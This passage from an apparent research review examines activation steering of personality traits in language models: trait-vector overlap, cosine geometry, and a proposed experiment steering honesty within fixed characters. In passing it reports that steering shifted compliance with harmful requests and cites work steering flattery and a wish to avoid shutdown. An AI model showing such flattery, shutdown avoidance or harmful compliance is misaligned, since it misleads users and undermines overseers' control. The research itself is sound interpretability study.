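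The study also shows that a direction can track a trait without being part of what causes it, which matters to anyone who scores traits from activations. Yap could predict risk calibration from the activations about as accurately as tool use (an R² of .80 against .79), but the tool-use vector increased useful actions while the risk vector only suppressed questions.

### Claims of independent traits

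Feng, Zhao and colleagues were more optimistic. They made persona vectors for both ends of each Big Five trait in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and described the vectors as approximately perpendicular and easy to combine.

Their main test of independence kept an "outgoing" vector at a fixed strength and varied a "compassionate" one. Between the lowest and highest compassion settings, the agreeableness score rose from 85.3 to 98.4 out of 100, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. The result was similar at four neighbouring layers. This is direct evidence that the model's agreeableness can change with little effect on its extraversion, but the test covers only one pair of traits, and agreeableness had little room to rise.

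Other pairs overlapped much more. The cosine similarity between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular, was .75 for calm and dependable, .64 for outgoing and careless, and .60 for nervous and careless. These pairs don't seem approximately perpendicular.

Steering for nervousness raised the nervousness score by 83.8 points and the carelessness score by 15.4, or 18% as much. The two vectors have equal length and a cosine of .60, so one might have expected a figure nearer 60%. Steering with the carelessness vector raised the carelessness score from 2.8 to 83.8, so the model had no general resistance to carelessness that would explain the smaller rise.

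Adding the inventive and nervous vectors together gave almost the same inventiveness as the inventive vector alone and almost the same nervousness as the nervous vector alone. Separate dispositions would produce this result, but so would selection from a varied library of characters, if one vector favoured all the inventive characters and the other favoured all the nervous ones.

Traits linked to safety also changed. Without steering, the model complied with 25.3% of a set of harmful requests. The rate rose to 29.8% when the researchers steered it to be more inventive and fell to 20.5% when they steered it to be more conventional. The changes are small and may partly be noise, but a developer who wanted only a more creative assistant would want to know about them.

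Other work suggests that combining traits is often less orderly. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) steered two models with pairs of trait vectors from a set of 53. Some pairs worked well together and others interfered, depending on whether the model showed the traits by default.

When *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) removed the overlap between the Big Five directions by making them perpendicular, steering became much less effective. The paper therefore separated only the pairs whose cosine was above .5. Apparently, part of what made each vector work was shared with the others. That shared part could be a link between dispositions or a move towards a character who has several of the traits.

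### Why perpendicular directions can have overlapping effects

The angle between two directions describes activations at one layer. Behaviour depends on what the later layers do with those activations. Let *g* record how quickly a behaviour score changes as each activation changes. A small step along *v* then changes the score by approximately

*v* · *g*

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. Steering for honesty leaves warmth alone if *v* for honesty times *g* for warmth is zero. The angle between the honesty and warmth directions doesn't enter into this condition at all.

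Two invented networks with only two activations each show how far apart the two questions can be:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty direction | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Warmth direction | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Cosine between them | 0 | .71 |
| *g* for honesty | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| *g* for warmth | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Change in warmth when steering for honesty | 1 | 0 |
| Change in honesty when steering for warmth | 0 | 0 |

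In network A, the honesty and warmth directions are perpendicular, but steering for honesty raises warmth as much as steering for warmth does. Steering along either direction in network B changes only the intended trait, even though the two directions overlap heavily.

Directions in a space with many dimensions are also often nearly perpendicular by chance. In 2,048 dimensions, the size Yap worked with, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±.02. Yap's five vectors had cosines no higher than .09, though most came from different layers, and comparing vectors across layers means little. Two vectors can also be nearly perpendicular and still affect the same decision later in the network.

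The linear representation hypothesis, the theory behind much of this work, avoids the difficulty by defining angles so that concepts that don't interfere with each other are perpendicular. Most studies of trait vectors report ordinary cosines, to which that definition doesn't apply.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models on seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and a wish to avoid shutdown, and measured how steering for one behaviour changed the others. The angle between two behaviours' steering directions helped predict the effect, but only modestly. Raj also found that steering chosen to protect scores on three ability tests could still damage abilities that those tests didn't cover.

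Even one trait can have separate parts. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found different directions for a model's stated willingness to take risks and for how many risks it takes. Two of the behavioural directions kept 97% and 92% of their effect after the researchers removed what these shared with the self-report directions. This separation may explain the gap that Contreras found between questionnaires and behaviour. Steering studies should therefore measure what the model does, since steering may change only how the model describes itself.

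### Does steering still work once the character is fixed?

Nearly all of these studies steered a model in its default character. The results could therefore come from changing a trait within that character or from replacing the character with another.

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, came closest to separating these possibilities. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger. They used the resulting descriptions and scores to find a direction for each trait. The five directions were nearly perpendicular and correctly separated adjectives associated with the high and low ends of each trait.

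In a test of steering, the model had to choose the five statements that fitted best from a list of ten, half extraverted and half introverted. Steering along the extraversion direction moved its choices from one set to the other. But when the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect at any strength tested, including in the introverted direction. Steering also had little effect on open-ended answers.

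Strict selection predicts this, because a trait can change only if the character does. If the description has already settled the character, steering towards introversion cannot select a different one. A simpler explanation is that the steering may have been too weak. Frising and Balcells added the direction only at the last token of the prompt, while the model could draw on the description for every word of its answer.

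Blas and colleagues added their directions at every token of the answer. In 13 of 14 models, combining this steering with a personality prompt changed the trait 6% to 22% more than the prompt alone. But the prompt and the steering pushed the trait the same way, so this doesn't show whether steering can override a character.

No study in this report has steered one trait within several fixed characters and checked whether the same other traits change each time. Researchers could start with the stern auditor, the kindly schoolteacher and the default Assistant. For each character, they would find an honesty direction by comparing its honest and dishonest answers, matched for warmth because the direction could otherwise include a difference in warmth. They would then steer each character towards dishonesty at every token, adjusting the strength until honesty had fallen by the same amount in all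 three.

They would also need to check that each character was still present. The system prompt could give each one a few unrelated details, such as a favourite painter, a home town and a habit of speech, and later questions could test whether these survived. The main explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Does warmth fall with honesty? | Do the unrelated details survive? |
|---|---|---|
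| Separate dispositions | Not in any character | Yes |
| Linked dispositions | By about the same amount in each character | Yes |
| Character selection | By different amounts in different characters | Often not |

If selection is right, the warmth lost when honesty falls should differ between characters, because each has different neighbours in the library. A less honest auditor might turn into the ruthless villain from the first example in this reference. Honesty would fall from 92 to 20 and warmth from 40 to 12, or 0.39 points of warmth for each point of honesty. A less honest schoolteacher might turn into a flatterer who scores 40 for honesty and 90 for warmth, losing only 0.04 points of warmth for each point of honesty.

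Linked dispositions could also produce unequal results if one character was already near the end of a scale, so the researchers should also use characters with moderate warmth. Scores from individual conversations at half strength would help, because they should form two clusters if the model is switching characters.

The experiment needs two controls. Steering with a random direction of the same size would show how much warmth falls when steering merely disrupts the model, and a test of ability would show whether the answers had become less competent. Researchers should also repeat the experiment with warmth as the target, since spillover can run in only one direction, as in network A. If warmth scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, 200 conversations per character with steering and 200 without would measure each character's change with a standard error of 2 points, which is precise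 enough to distinguish the auditor's loss of warmth from the schoolteacher's.
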